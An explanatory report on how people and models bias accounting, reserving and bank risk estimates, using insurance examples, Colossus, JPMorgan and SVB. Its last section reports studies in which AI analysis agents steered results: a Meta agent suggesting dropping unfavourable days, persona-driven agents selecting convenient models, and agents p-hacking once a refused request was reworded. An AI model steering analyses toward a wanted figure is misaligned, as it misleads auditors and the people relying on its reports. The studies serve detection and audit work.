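The outcomes a model learns to predict are called labels. If the labels are managers' past estimates, the model is trained to reproduce any bias in them, which it need not learn if the labels are final costs. Suppose the insurer with 10,000 open claims has set its reserves 4% too low for years. A model that reproduces its reserving practice perfectly will estimate 0.96 × $95.8 million, or about $92.0 million. Management wants that figure, although nobody gave the model the profit target. Testing the model against past reserves would show no error.

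A company may have little choice about the labels it uses to train a model, because slow liability claims and goodwill provide few final outcomes, if any. Managers often have the most discretion over these estimates.

Evidence from another field suggests that models inherit most, but perhaps not all, of the bias in human labels. In the field experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed more of the rare cases they were looking for when such cases made up 20% of the reference examples than when they made up 50%. Models trained on their labels showed the same pattern, though the researchers suggest that the models may not have inherited the bias in full. (Developers also train language models on people's approval, which brings problems of its own.)

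Managers' bias can also enter a model through its inputs, if these include managers' own estimates. Ding and colleagues found possible evidence of this. Insurers with very small profits set their reserves lower by about 0.5% of assets. The corresponding figure was 0.2% for the models without managers' estimates (not statistically significant) and 0.4% for the models with them (significant only at the 10% level). The standard errors were almost 0.3%, so the difference between the two sets of models could easily be chance. The result is still some of the most direct evidence from real accounts that a reserving model can pick up managers' bias. Adding managers' estimates usually made the models more accurate, so an insurer might accept the risk.

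A model that learns from final costs can correct a biased input if the bias is constant. If claims handlers always expect claims to cost 4% less than they do, the model learns to scale their figures up. The correction fails when the bias changes. Suppose the handlers' figures were accurate during the training years, but this year management presses the handlers to lower them by 4%. If the model gives those figures half the weight in its estimate, the estimate will be about 2% too low, or $1.9 million in the example.

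Random errors in the inputs do less harm to the total. *On the use of case estimate and transactional payment data* (2026) tested neural networks that used case estimates, which are handlers' estimates for individual claims. Adding random noise to these estimates left the central forecasts much the same but made them more variable. Another distortion tested did more harm to the forecasts.

### When managers can influence the outcomes

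Final costs are safer labels than estimates, but managers also have some influence over them, especially over when they become final. Many datasets contain only closed claims, and *Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving* (2026) notes that claims that take longer to settle tend to be larger. An insurer that is slow to settle its most expensive claims will therefore have a training set that understates the average cost of a claim. In the running example, if half of the claims above $20,000 are still open and the builder uses only closed ones, the average falls from $9,578 to about $9,016, and the reserve would be $90.2 million.

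A bank has similar influence over its loan data. It decides when to write off a loan, and it can often extend the loan of a struggling borrower who would otherwise default. If the bank's records then show the loan in good standing, the next model trained on them will treat similar borrowers as safer than they are.

The ten-year payment totals in the insurance study are harder to distort in this way, since the insurer has to pay its claims eventually. But the totals aren't known for ten years, and companies need an estimate before then.

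### Why minimising absolute error gives $80.0 million

Bias can also come from the training target, even if every label is correct. Suppose a builder has no information that distinguishes one open claim from another, so the model must predict the same cost for all of them. The builder trains it to minimise the average absolute error. Raising the prediction by a dollar reduces the error by a dollar on every claim that costs more than the prediction, and increases it by a dollar on every claim that costs less. The best prediction is therefore the one with half the claims on either side, which is the median:

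10,000 × $8,000 = $80.0 million

This is 16.5% below the unbiased reserve of $95.8 million. Minimising the squared error would give the mean and therefore the right total. The absolute error is a reasonable target for estimating the typical claim, but a reserve must also cover the expensive ones. Bertomeu cites the same effect in human forecasters, who will give the median if they aim to minimise absolute errors.

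Training a model to predict the mean doesn't guarantee an unbiased total either. *Autocalibration and Tweedie-dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning* (2021) reports that boosting models and neural networks trained with the usual statistical measures of error generally underestimate total claims significantly, even on their training data. One reason is that builders often stop training early to keep the model from memorising the data. *Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving* found a large and consistent downward bias in experiments on reserves, where large claims were rare and the models severely underestimated them.

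A simple check for bias is to compare the sum of a model's predictions with the observed total in its training data. *The Balance Property* (2026) calls a guarantee that the two match the "balance property". Some standard regression models have this property automatically, but boosted trees don't. In the comparisons in *From Point to probabilistic gradient boosting for claim frequency and severity prediction* (2024), LightGBM, a popular version of boosted trees, had the largest error in the total number of claims in every dataset. A builder can restore the balance by scaling all the predictions up, though the predictions for some groups of claims may still be too low and others too high.

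These biases can arise without anyone intending them. But if a model's estimate is too low by accident and management wants a low reserve, management has little reason to look for the fault.

### Why capping large claims gives $91.5 million

Now suppose that the builder uses the right target but first caps the training data, so that any claim above $20,000 counts as $20,000. This changes only 6.3% of the claims. The average becomes:

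$7,883 from claims below the cap + 0.0634 × $20,000 from claims above it ≈ $9,150

The reserve is then about $91.5 million, just below the $92 million management needs. Deleting the large claims instead of capping them would reduce it to $84.2 million.

There are good reasons to limit the influence of very large claims, since traditional reserving methods are very vulnerable to outliers, according to *On the impact of outliers in loss reserving* (2022). The paper derives formulas for how much the reserve changes when one entry in a claims triangle changes, and finds that entries in the corners can have the largest effect. An honest actuary can use such formulas to decide which figures to check, but someone who wants a lower reserve could also use them to decide which figures to question. Capping large claims introduces bias only if the actuary doesn't add back the expected cost above the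 cap, which is $4.3 million here.

A simple back-test would catch the $80.0 million estimate but could easily miss the $91.5 million one. Suppose the insurer sets aside 500 settled claims that the model hasn't seen and compares their predicted and actual totals. The actual total would average $4.79 million, with a standard deviation of about $0.14 million. The median model would predict $4.0 million, more than five standard deviations below that average.

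However, the back-test has to compare totals. If the insurer ranks models by average absolute error, the median model will rank first, with an average error of about $4,320 a claim, compared with about $4,520 for a model that predicts the unbiased mean.

The capped model predicts $4.58 million for the same 500 claims, only about 1.5 standard deviations too low, so a test at the 5% level would miss the bias more often than not. With 2,000 claims, the gap would be about three standard deviations and the test would probably detect it. But if the builder caps the data before setting the test claims aside, the test claims are capped too, and the model's prediction will match their capped total on average, however many claims there are. Someone has to test the model on the original claim amounts to detect the bias.

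### Colossus and the choice of past settlements

The US insurer Allstate and its regulators had a dispute over the choice of past claims used to adjust Colossus, a program that valued injury claims. Colossus is comparable to a trained reserving model because Allstate regularly adjusted it to match past settlements, so its output depended on which claims people selected. However, it wasn't a reserving model, and it consisted mostly of fixed rules.

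The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010) describes Colossus, which Allstate used on about half of its car injury claims. An adjuster entered the details of an injury, and about 10,000 rules converted them into severity points. A curve then converted the points into a dollar range for general damages, such as pain and suffering. Every 12 to 18 months, Allstate updated the curve using recent settlements in each region, a process it called tuning.

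In *Low Ball*, Romano and Hunter (2012), two critics from a consumer group, accuse insurers of abusing this process. One of them was formerly Allstate's top expert on Colossus. They describe how an insurer could remove jury verdicts and unusually high settlements from the tuning data. The remaining settlements would then be close to what Colossus already recommended, so the insurer would see no need to raise Colossus's values. They also say an insurer could reduce all the values by a fixed percentage. They quote an Allstate document, made public through a lawsuit, that describes Colossus as "tuned about 20% less" than the average for the company's regions.

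Their evidence is stronger on what insurers wanted than on what outlier removal achieved. The vendor advertised average savings of 19.8%, but that is a sales claim and doesn't separate the effect of removing outliers from the effect of cutting all values. A rival vendor's paper put the lasting savings at 1% to 7%, partly because adjusters learned how to answer the program's questions to get a higher figure.

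In 2010, after an 18-month examination, Allstate settled with regulators in 45 states. It admitted no fault but agreed to pay $10 million, mainly to train regulators to examine this kind of software. Insurance Journal reported that New York's insurance superintendent said the examination had found "no systemic underpayment of bodily injury claims". The examiners analysed data on nearly two million claims and found no evidence of impropriety in any particular claim selection or tuning, but they wanted closer oversight of how Allstate chose claims for tuning. According to ProgramBusiness' *Allstate agrees to pay $10M to states in claims handling settlement*, a New York official said there had been "too much subjectivity" in the choice and that Allstate had left out court awards. Hemenway (2010) reports that the same official said Colossus did not always reflect regional differences or recently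 settled claims.

The regulators' finding doesn't settle the dispute. The examiners decided not to review individual claim files, so they didn't check what particular injuries were worth. Comparing payments with Colossus's recommendations can't show this either, because the recommendations influenced the payments. But the critics didn't show how much less claimants received because of the missing outliers.

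The new tuning procedure in the agreement still used Colossus's own output to decide which settlements to review. Allstate would flag a settlement for possible removal if it was at least 50% above or below the top of the recommended range. It would then divide the total paid on the remaining claims by the total recommended, and generally adjust the curve if the result was below 0.98 or above 1.02.

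This rule treats high and low settlements alike, but it can lower values because the most expensive claims are much further from the average than the cheapest ones. Suppose the insurer in the running example starts with the unbiased prediction of $9,578 a claim and removes every claim more than 50% above or below it. The remaining claims average about $8,600, or 90% of the prediction, so the insurer lowers its values to match. The reserve falls from $95.8 million to $86.0 million. If the insurer repeats the procedure around the new prediction, the reserve falls to about $79.2 million.

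The effect on Colossus should be smaller, since its recommendations vary with the injury and settlements should therefore be closer to them. The agreement also requires a reviewer to confirm, before any removal, that factors outside Colossus's scope significantly influenced the payment, and head office has to recheck at least 10% of the removals. But the critics' organisation, the Consumer Federation of America (2014), objected that tuning is cumulative, so better rules don't undo the effects of earlier tuning. In its view, the only complete remedy was to reinstall the program and set its values from scratch.

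## Bias from choosing among models and assumptions

A company that fits several models and books the figure it likes best can end up with a biased reserve, even if its data are complete and its training target is sound. Each model may be defensible on its own, but the bias comes from how people choose between them. This is a form of steering, which is any human choice that moves a model's estimate towards a preferred number.

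### Equally accurate models that disagree

Suppose repair costs were flat for years and then rose by 5% last year. One model treats the rise as the start of a trend and adds another 5% for claims that the insurer will pay next year. Another treats it as a one-off. Both models fit the past equally well because they differ only in their forecasts. If the first model gives the unbiased reserve of $95.8 million, the second gives $91.2 million, which is low enough for management to meet its profit target.

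Researchers call this model multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (Albini, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) measured it in forecasting. The researchers trained 19 types of neural network on 11 public datasets, and for each dataset kept every model whose error on validation data was within 5% of the best. Of the 173 Bitcoin models they kept, 75 predicted that the price would rise over the following week and 98 that it would fall. Of the 208 models they kept for Spanish electricity prices, 98 predicted a higher price after 24 hours and 110 a lower one. In about 80% of the individual steps across all the datasets, at least one model predicted a rise while another predicted a fall.

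Models can disagree this much because an accuracy score is an average over many forecasts, so two models with the same total error can make their errors in different places. The gap between the most extreme forecasts was also about 40% wider at the last forecast step than at the first. This widening matters for liability claims, which an insurer may still be paying ten years later.

None of the datasets contained insurance claims, though, and the amount of disagreement varied widely. Bitcoin is hard to predict, so an even split there is unsurprising. On a collection of monthly US economic series, the gap between extreme forecasts was less than a tenth of the average gap across all the datasets. An insurer would have to measure the disagreement among its own models.

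Some of the choices that separate these models involve no professional judgment. Albini and colleagues trained their networks with ten different random seeds, numbers that determine the random starting point of the training. An actuary can give professional reasons for or against capping large claims, but not for preferring one seed to another. If the reserve depends on the seed, management can choose the seed that gives the reserve it wants, and the file will show only one ordinary model.

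It is also possible to search directly for a convenient model. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes methods that search the nearly equally accurate models for one with a wanted property. Researchers use them to find models that discriminate less between groups of people. The same methods could find a model that gives a reserve below $92 million, and an AI agent that writes its own code could run the search unattended.

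### The lowest of twenty estimates

Suppose the insurer's analysts fit 20 equally accurate models, and the estimates scatter around the unbiased reserve in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3%. The lowest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve falls, on average, 1.87 standard deviations below the middle:

95.8 × (1 − 1.87 × 0.03) ≈ $90.4 million

That is 5.6% below the unbiased reserve, although none of the 20 models is wrong. Any of them would have been an unbiased choice if the company had committed to it before seeing the results.

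| Models fitted | Expected lowest estimate | Chance that at least one is $92 million or less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $95.8 million | 9% |
| 5 | $92.4 million | 39% |
| 10 | $91.4 million | 63% |
| 20 | $90.4 million | 86% |
| 100 | $88.6 million | over 99% |

Management doesn't need to choose the lowest figure. On average, about two of the 20 models would produce estimates of $92 million or less, and management could pick whichever is easier to explain.

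A much milder habit also produces bias. Suppose management accepts the first estimate if it is $95.8 million or lower, and otherwise asks for a second model and books the lower of the two estimates. Over many years the reserves would average about 1.4% too low, or $1.4 million a year. This can happen without anyone intending it, because people tend to check results they find surprising or unwelcome. A manager who checks only when the reserve seems too high will bias it downwards.

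The calculation assumes that the 20 estimates are independent. Models fitted to the same claims share some errors, so the whole group may be too high or too low, and choosing the lowest adds a further bias. If the 20 are minor variations on four or five models, the lowest will be closer to the middle, perhaps nearer to the table's figure for five models.

An insurer could avoid the problem by averaging all 20 estimates. The average would have a standard deviation of only about $0.6 million, which puts $92 million almost six standard deviations below its mean. Management could still influence which models go into the average, so the insurer would have to choose the models before anyone saw the estimates.

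The company could also disclose the range. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes "tethered hacking intervals", which Coker, Rudin and King defined in 2021 to measure how far a statistic varies across all models that are about as accurate as the best one. For this insurer, the interval would typically run from about $90 million to $101 million. A reader who saw it next to a reserve of $92 million would know the company had booked a figure near the bottom of the range, but would not know why.

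### An impairment that two small changes remove

Choosing assumptions has the same effect as choosing models, and in an impairment test very small choices can be enough. Take again the business from the goodwill example, which the company carries at $150 million and expects to produce $10 million of cash next year. A discount rate of 9% and growth of 2% led to an impairment of about $7 million. With 8.5% and 2.25%, the business is worth:

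10 / (0.085 − 0.0225) = $160 million

There is then no impairment. The table gives the value, in millions of dollars, for some nearby assumptions.

| Discount rate | Growth of 1.75% | Growth of 2% | Growth of 2.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 148.1 | 153.8 | 160.0 |
| 9% | 137.9 | 142.9 | 148.1 |
| 9.5% | 129.0 | 133.3 | 137.9 |

The value is so sensitive because the calculation divides the cash flow by the small gap between the two rates. The impairment disappears once that gap falls from 7 percentage points to 6.67. Management could also keep both rates unchanged and raise the cash flow forecast to $10.5 million, which gives a value of exactly $150 million.

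Honest valuers could easily disagree by half a percentage point on the discount rate, and nobody knows how fast a business will grow in the long run. But only two of the nine combinations in the table avoid a write-down. If the company's analysis uses one of them, an auditor has good reason to ask how many others the company tried. A machine learning model that forecasts next year's cash flow doesn't remove this discretion, because somebody still has to set the discount rate and the long-run growth rate.

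### Scenario weights and overlays in bank allowances

A bank's allowance depends on the future of the economy as well as on its borrowers. Under the IASB's rules, the bank has to consider several possible outcomes and weight them by probability, without bias. Suppose its models predict credit losses of $60 million in a strong economy, $100 million in an average one and $260 million in a recession. With weights of 20%, 50% and 30%, the allowance is:

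0.20 × 60 + 0.50 × 100 + 0.30 × 260 = $140 million

If the bank keeps the same loans and loan models but lowers the weight on the recession to 20% and raises the other two to 25% and 55%, the allowance falls to $122 million and profit before tax is $18 million higher.

A bank can rarely tell from experience that a weight was wrong. A year without a recession is consistent with both a 20% and a 30% chance of one. If each year is treated as an independent trial, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need roughly 120 years of outcomes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the two. Economists' forecasts give the bank some guidance, but they disagree, so the bank can also choose among forecasters.

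An overlay gives management more direct control, because people often decide the amount after seeing the model's result. It may be justified, since a model fitted to ordinary years won't reflect how a pandemic or a sudden jump in energy prices affects borrowers. But a bank that has just had a very good year could also add $18 million for "economic uncertainty" as a cookie jar reserve.

A researcher could test overlays for bias much as one would test loan-loss provisions, by checking whether the part not explained by the loans and the economic outlook moves with the bank's profit before the overlay. Overlays that grow in good years and shrink in bad ones would suggest that managers are smoothing profits. But the same pattern could arise without bias, because in a lending boom banks earn higher profits and also make more loans that will later go bad.

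### What banks did with their own risk models

Banks have similar freedom over the models that help set their capital requirements. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and regulators require more of it for riskier loans. Under the international rules known as Basel II, many banks could use their own models to estimate how risky their loans were. These regulatory estimates are comparable to accounting estimates, though not the same, and they come from real banks with a strong motive to report low risk.

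Banks have a motive to choose models that estimate a lower chance of default, because lower estimates reduce the capital they need. Under the Basel formula for an ordinary corporate loan, lowering the estimate from 2% to 1% cuts the loan's risk weight from about 115% to 92%, so the bank needs about a fifth less capital for the same loan.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied Germany's introduction of the model-based approach. Banks adopted it in stages, so the researchers could use data on individual loans to compare loans under the two systems. A working paper version reports that banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. An earlier version of the paper reports that loans made under the model-based approach had higher default and loss rates but significantly lower risk weights.

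Germany introduced the new system shortly before the financial crisis, when even a model built in good faith could easily have been too optimistic. But two other findings suggest that bad luck was not the only cause of the underreporting. Banks charged higher interest on the loans that their models rated as safer, so they probably knew that these loans were risky. The underreporting was also larger at banks that had more to gain from it.

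Comparing different banks' estimates for the same borrower rules out another innocent explanation, that some banks have safer customers. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, did this with syndicated loans, which several banks make together to one company, each producing its own risk estimate. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, even after the researchers controlled for lasting differences between banks, such as a generally optimistic model. Across whole portfolios, the estimated chance of default differed by as much as one percentage point.

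In the published version, Plosser and Santos found that the weaker banks' estimates explained less of the variation in loan prices than those of well-capitalised banks. This suggests that the weaker banks weren't less worried simply because they knew their borrowers better, since better information should have made their estimates explain more of the variation. Poor modelling could explain the weak link with prices, but it doesn't readily explain why the estimates were too low instead of merely erratic. The bias was also greater for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate saves more capital or is harder to challenge.

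Banks also model their trading risk using value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most that a portfolio will lose over a set period, except on a small percentage of occasions. When a loss exceeds this estimate, regulators count a violation, so outsiders can check a bank's VaR within months. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found that a fall in a bank's equity capital led to substantially more violations in the following quarter. Their data covered banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. In their first draft, they reported that a one-standard-deviation fall in equity tripled the number of violations.

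If daily results follow a bell curve and a bank is supposed to exceed its VaR on 1% of days, reporting a figure 20% too low makes violations about three times as frequent. A 25% rise in market volatility that the model doesn't yet reflect has the same effect. Equity tends to fall when markets become volatile, so an honest bank could also have more violations when its equity is low. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of underreporting changes abruptly. Their results supported a causal link between the wish to save capital and underreporting.

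Together the three studies are good evidence that a statistical model doesn't protect an estimate from the interests of the people who build it. The amount of capital the bank wanted to hold was not an input to the models, and regulators supervised their use. But the studies compare estimates with motives and outcomes, so they can't show which choices produced the low figures. Official investigations of individual banks are more useful for identifying those choices.

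### JPMorgan's new value-at-risk model

JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. Traders in London had bought them for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which managed about $350 billion of surplus deposits. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) describes how the office replaced its value-at-risk (VaR) model, which estimated potential losses, while the portfolio was losing money. JPMorgan published VaR in its quarterly reports, although it isn't an accounting estimate. Like managers who want a particular accounting estimate, the traders wanted a low VaR because they had to keep it below a limit.

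On 16 January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its own limit of $125 million. The bank temporarily raised its limit to $140 million. The email asking the chief executive to approve the increase mentioned that a forthcoming model would reduce the office's VaR by 44%. The bank approved the new model on 30 January and applied it from 27 January. For that day, the new model gave a VaR of $66 million, while the old one gave $132 million.

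A proposal to lower the office's limit to $70 million was not adopted, so the traders could buy more. The portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. On 6 April the new model gave $68 million and the old one $192 million. JPMorgan went back to the old model in May.

There is direct evidence that the office wanted lower figures. In December 2011 the head of the trading operation had sent a plan to cut the portfolio's risk-weighted assets by $13 billion, $7 billion of it by changing models. Risk-weighted assets determine how much capital a bank needs. During the breach, the office's chief risk officer called the new model the more important of two remedies.

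JPMorgan also had innocent explanations, some of them quite strong. The office had started developing the model in 2011, well before the breach, and the bank attributed the project to new international capital rules. Staff also believed that the old model exaggerated the risk. Losses should exceed a 95% VaR on about 12 or 13 trading days a year, but Patrick Hagan, who designed the new model, told investigators that they hadn't exceeded it once in the previous year. If the days were independent, the chance of that with a correct model would be about three in a million. Hagan had written that the new method would generally give higher figures, and was surprised that the VaR had halved.

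A mistake probably caused part of the fall. Hagan had to enter data into spreadsheets by hand every day, and JPMorgan's own review found a calculation error that probably halved the measured volatility. Nobody seems to have planned this. The motive better explains why the mistake survived than why it was made. The bank normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months, but this time it did only limited back-testing. The reviewers found problems and approved the model before anyone had fixed them. JPMorgan later acknowledged some evidence that pressure had sped up the review and might have made the reviewers more willing to overlook flaws. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no sign that the reviewers asked why the new figures were so much lower.

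In March a separate model indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion over a year in stressed markets. The office's chief market risk officer wrote that the numbers looked "like garbage", and the head of trading disputed the method. The bank's modelling team replied that the model hadn't changed and that $33 billion of additional positions explained the increase. The eventual loss was close to $6.3 billion, though this is partly a coincidence because the model calculated a worst case, not a forecast. Still, the office challenged the high figure after accepting the low one, like the manager who asks for a second model only when the first reserve is too high.

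Two models set the capital requirement for different parts of the portfolio, and Hagan then suggested dividing the positions between them in whatever way gave the lowest total requirement. In an email, he described this as "automatically finding the best results" of an arbitrary and complicated formula. In statistical terms, he wanted to search over specifications, where a specification is one complete set of choices about data, variables, model and assumptions. Colleagues warned him not to put such things in writing. The bank eventually let him design the initial split but didn't let the office move positions afterwards.

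Hagan thought the rules overstated the risk, and regulators did allow banks some discretion over which model to apply, so his reasoning wasn't obviously dishonest. But someone who believes the official figure is too high will see each change that lowers it as a correction, and may stop looking for errors once the figure seems right.

### Silicon Valley Bank's deposits

An assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits made a large difference to Silicon Valley Bank's measured interest-rate risk. The bank failed in March 2023 with about $212 billion of assets. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, the bank had been breaching its limits for long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it dealt with the breach by changing the deposit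 assumption in its model.

The relevant measure is the value of the bank's assets minus the value of its liabilities, recalculated for a rise in interest rates. A deposit that pays no interest is cheap funding, which becomes more valuable to the bank when rates rise. The longer the model predicts the deposit will stay, the more this gain offsets the losses on securities.

For example, suppose a bank has $100 billion of deposits that pay no interest and that customers will withdraw all at once. If they withdraw the money after 5.5 years, a rise in rates from 2% to 4% reduces the present value of what the bank owes by about $9.1 billion. If they withdraw it after 12 years, the reduction is about $16.4 billion. If the same rise cuts the value of the bank's assets by $20 billion, the modelled loss is $10.9 billion under the first assumption and $3.6 billion under the second, even though the securities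 and customers are the same.

The two periods come from allegations by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US agency that insures deposits. *FDIC Lays Out a Case Against Former SVB Officers and Directors*, by bankregblog, recounts the FDIC's allegation that the bank changed its assumption from 5.5 years to 12. It quotes a January 2022 report to the bank's risk committee that proposed "managing EVE sensitivity through deposit modeling", where EVE is economic value of equity, the measure described above. The bank had hired a consultant to advise on the assumptions.

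The bank changed another set of assumptions in October 2022. It had been failing its own stress tests of whether it could meet withdrawals, and at the end of August the modelled shortfall was about $18 billion over 30 days. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* reports that new methods reduced the modelled need for cash by about $8 billion for undrawn loan commitments and $5 billion for payments within the day. The bank also took some real steps, such as borrowing more from the Federal Home Loan Banks. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew over $40 billion in a day, and management expected them to withdraw more than $100 billion the next day.

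The run alone doesn't prove that the assumptions were biased. It was far faster than any earlier run on a large bank, and a bank that had kept the 5.5-year assumption would also have been unprepared for it. Supervisors had criticised the stress tests in 2021, so the bank had reason to keep revising them, and the Federal Reserve found the intent behind the October changes "not clear". The consultant's involvement is also ambiguous, because a bank might hire an expert either to improve an estimate or to support a figure it had already chosen.

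The evidence for bias is the timing and direction of the changes. The bank made both changes while it was over a limit or short of a requirement, and both changes reduced the measured risk. The Federal Reserve called the deposit assumptions "counterintuitive". Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk. The bank also did not back-test its interest-rate models by comparing their predictions with what later happened.

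## AI agents that search for the analysis someone wants

At JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank, people changed the models by hand. An analysis agent can now do much of that work in minutes. Given an insurer's claim files and a question, it writes code, fits a model, reads the result, decides what to change and runs the next version. It might start with a model that treats the rise in repair costs as a trend and gives $95.8 million, then switch to one that treats the rise as a one-off and gives $91.2 million. It can also try a cap on large claims, a shorter history or another training target before reporting one figure with reasons.

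An analyst choosing among three ways to treat large claims, three lengths of history, four assumptions about repair costs, three training targets and three types of model has 324 possible specifications. At half a day each, trying them all would take 162 working days. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, paid about $1.68 for an agent to fit 100 specifications to survey data, which took roughly 15 minutes. At that price, all 324 would cost about $5. Claim files might be harder to work with, but even at a hundred times the price, the search would cost far less than the $3.8 million of extra profit.

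Choosing an analysis after seeing which one gives the wanted result is an old problem that researchers call p-hacking. It used to take analysts a lot of time, which limited it. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened at Meta when an agent removed that limit. Staff use the agent to analyse product experiments, and they usually want positive results. In a number of sessions, the agent recommended ways of getting them, such as dropping the days with unfavourable readings.

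Meta designed the agent to choose which procedures to run, while fixed code produced all the numbers. An insurer that locks down its reserving software could therefore still get a biased reserve if an agent chooses the software's inputs. Daley and colleagues don't report how often the agent gave such advice, and their evidence comes from product experiments rather than accounts, but evidence from live use in a company is rare. Meta now audits completed sessions for this kind of search.

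### Ten rounds of ten models

An agent may search for a particular result without being asked to. Miao and colleagues gave each agent a persona, a short paragraph stating a belief that some researchers hold, such as a pro-immigration or anti-immigration position. They gave every agent the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously and did not ask any agent for a particular finding.

The agents ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Sonnet 4.6. In each of ten rounds, an agent fitted ten models, and it could review all its earlier results before choosing the next ten. After the last round, it picked one of its 100 models as its finding. The four questions were how immigration affects attitudes to the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass. The experiment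 used 20 agents for each of two opposing beliefs on each question and produced 160 reports.

On all four questions, agents with opposing beliefs reported different results from the same data. On the immigration question, the agents can be compared with 42 human research teams whose views were known and who had already analysed the same surveys. The teams estimated how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average estimates of the pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams differed by 2.8 percentage points. The agents' estimates differed by 2.0 points, which is 72% of the human gap when calculated from the unrounded figures.

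Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The 0.8-point gap that remained must therefore have come from the agents' choices. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers switched to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and when they told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate.

The agents logged every model they fitted, so the researchers could see where the bias arose. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap then widened from round to round as they tried different kinds of model, which Miao and colleagues call exploration. It widened again at the final choice, or selection, because agents tended to pick a model whose result was closer to their assigned belief than their average result in the tenth round. Exploration and selection both contributed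 substantially to the gap on every question.

The logs also contain the agents' reasoning. Two agents got almost the same small negative estimate from a simple regression. The one with the anti-immigration persona treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The one with the pro-immigration persona attributed it to differences between countries and decided to control for them. Controlling for such differences is often good practice, but doing so only after an unwelcome result biases the estimate. Managers bias a reserve in the same way if they ask for a second model only when the first reserve is higher than they want.

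Exploration and selection could each have a modest effect and together still give an insurer its preferred number. Suppose exploration lowers the average of an agent's 100 estimates by 1%, from $95.8 million to $94.8 million, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 3%. If the agent then selects an estimate one standard deviation below that average, it reports $92.0 million. Someone who compared that figure with the agent's log would find it low but unremarkable, because exploration had already lowered the average of the logged estimates.

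### Why most of the reports passed review

An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports, or 86%, and the gaps between the agents are based only on those reports. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics then judged 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each. They didn't know which persona was behind an analysis or that an AI agent had produced it. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40 analyses, or 78%. The AI reviewer passed analyses on the two sides of each question at similar rates, so worse work on one side doesn't explain the gaps.

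These pass rates make the agents look slightly better than they were. Another AI agent had checked the reports before the review and repaired faults in their statistical inference, and the human reviewers often disagreed with each other. They could judge whether the chosen analysis was sound, but even better reviewers could not have told why the agent picked it. The reviewers saw only a summary of the analysis, with about as much detail as a published paper gives, and nothing about the other 99 models. An auditor who reads a memo justifying the $92 million figure is in the same position unless the company keeps the agent's log and hands it over. Miao and colleagues use logs from many agents to calculate how unusual a reported result is, with a measure they call the m-value.

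A stated belief doesn't always have this effect. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) used the same immigration surveys with newer models, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Each agent ran 20 times with no stated belief and 20 times with the stated belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The average estimate hardly changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents.

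The two teams' results disagree partly because they measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the models in a run, so selecting one at the end couldn't affect the result. But exploration should still have moved the average. This effect may only build up when an agent has to go through many rounds and sees its earlier results each time, or newer AI models may be less susceptible to it. The two experiments can't show whether either explanation is correct.

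### Requests that agents refuse and requests they accept

*Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (Asher and colleagues, 2026) tested more direct pressure in 640 sessions, using data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. Balani and Panda (2026) summarise the results in *Reporting Under Pressure*. The two agents refused open requests for a significant result and called them scientific misconduct. But when the request presented the same search as a legitimate way to report uncertainty, the agents searched systematically through specifications. Their results were more inflated where the research design left more choices open.

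A refusal of this kind would give an insurer little protection, because a principal may properly ask to see the reserve under other assumptions. An honest request for alternatives can have exactly the same wording as a request from a manager who is looking for $92 million. The difference is in how the manager uses the answers, which the agent may never see. The link with open choices suggests that the risk is greater for slow liability claims and goodwill than for bad debts that become clear within a year.

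In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) collected 4,946 runs from four models on three datasets. They told some agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, and instructed others to look for specifications that supported it. Statements about plausibility alone had a modest effect. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, for the persona most strongly encouraged to search than for the most sceptical persona.

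An AI auditor read the full record of each run, including the code. It rejected more than half of the runs in which the agent was told to search for support, compared with about 22% of the others. Access to the record therefore seems to help, but the instructions still shifted the conclusions of the runs that passed.

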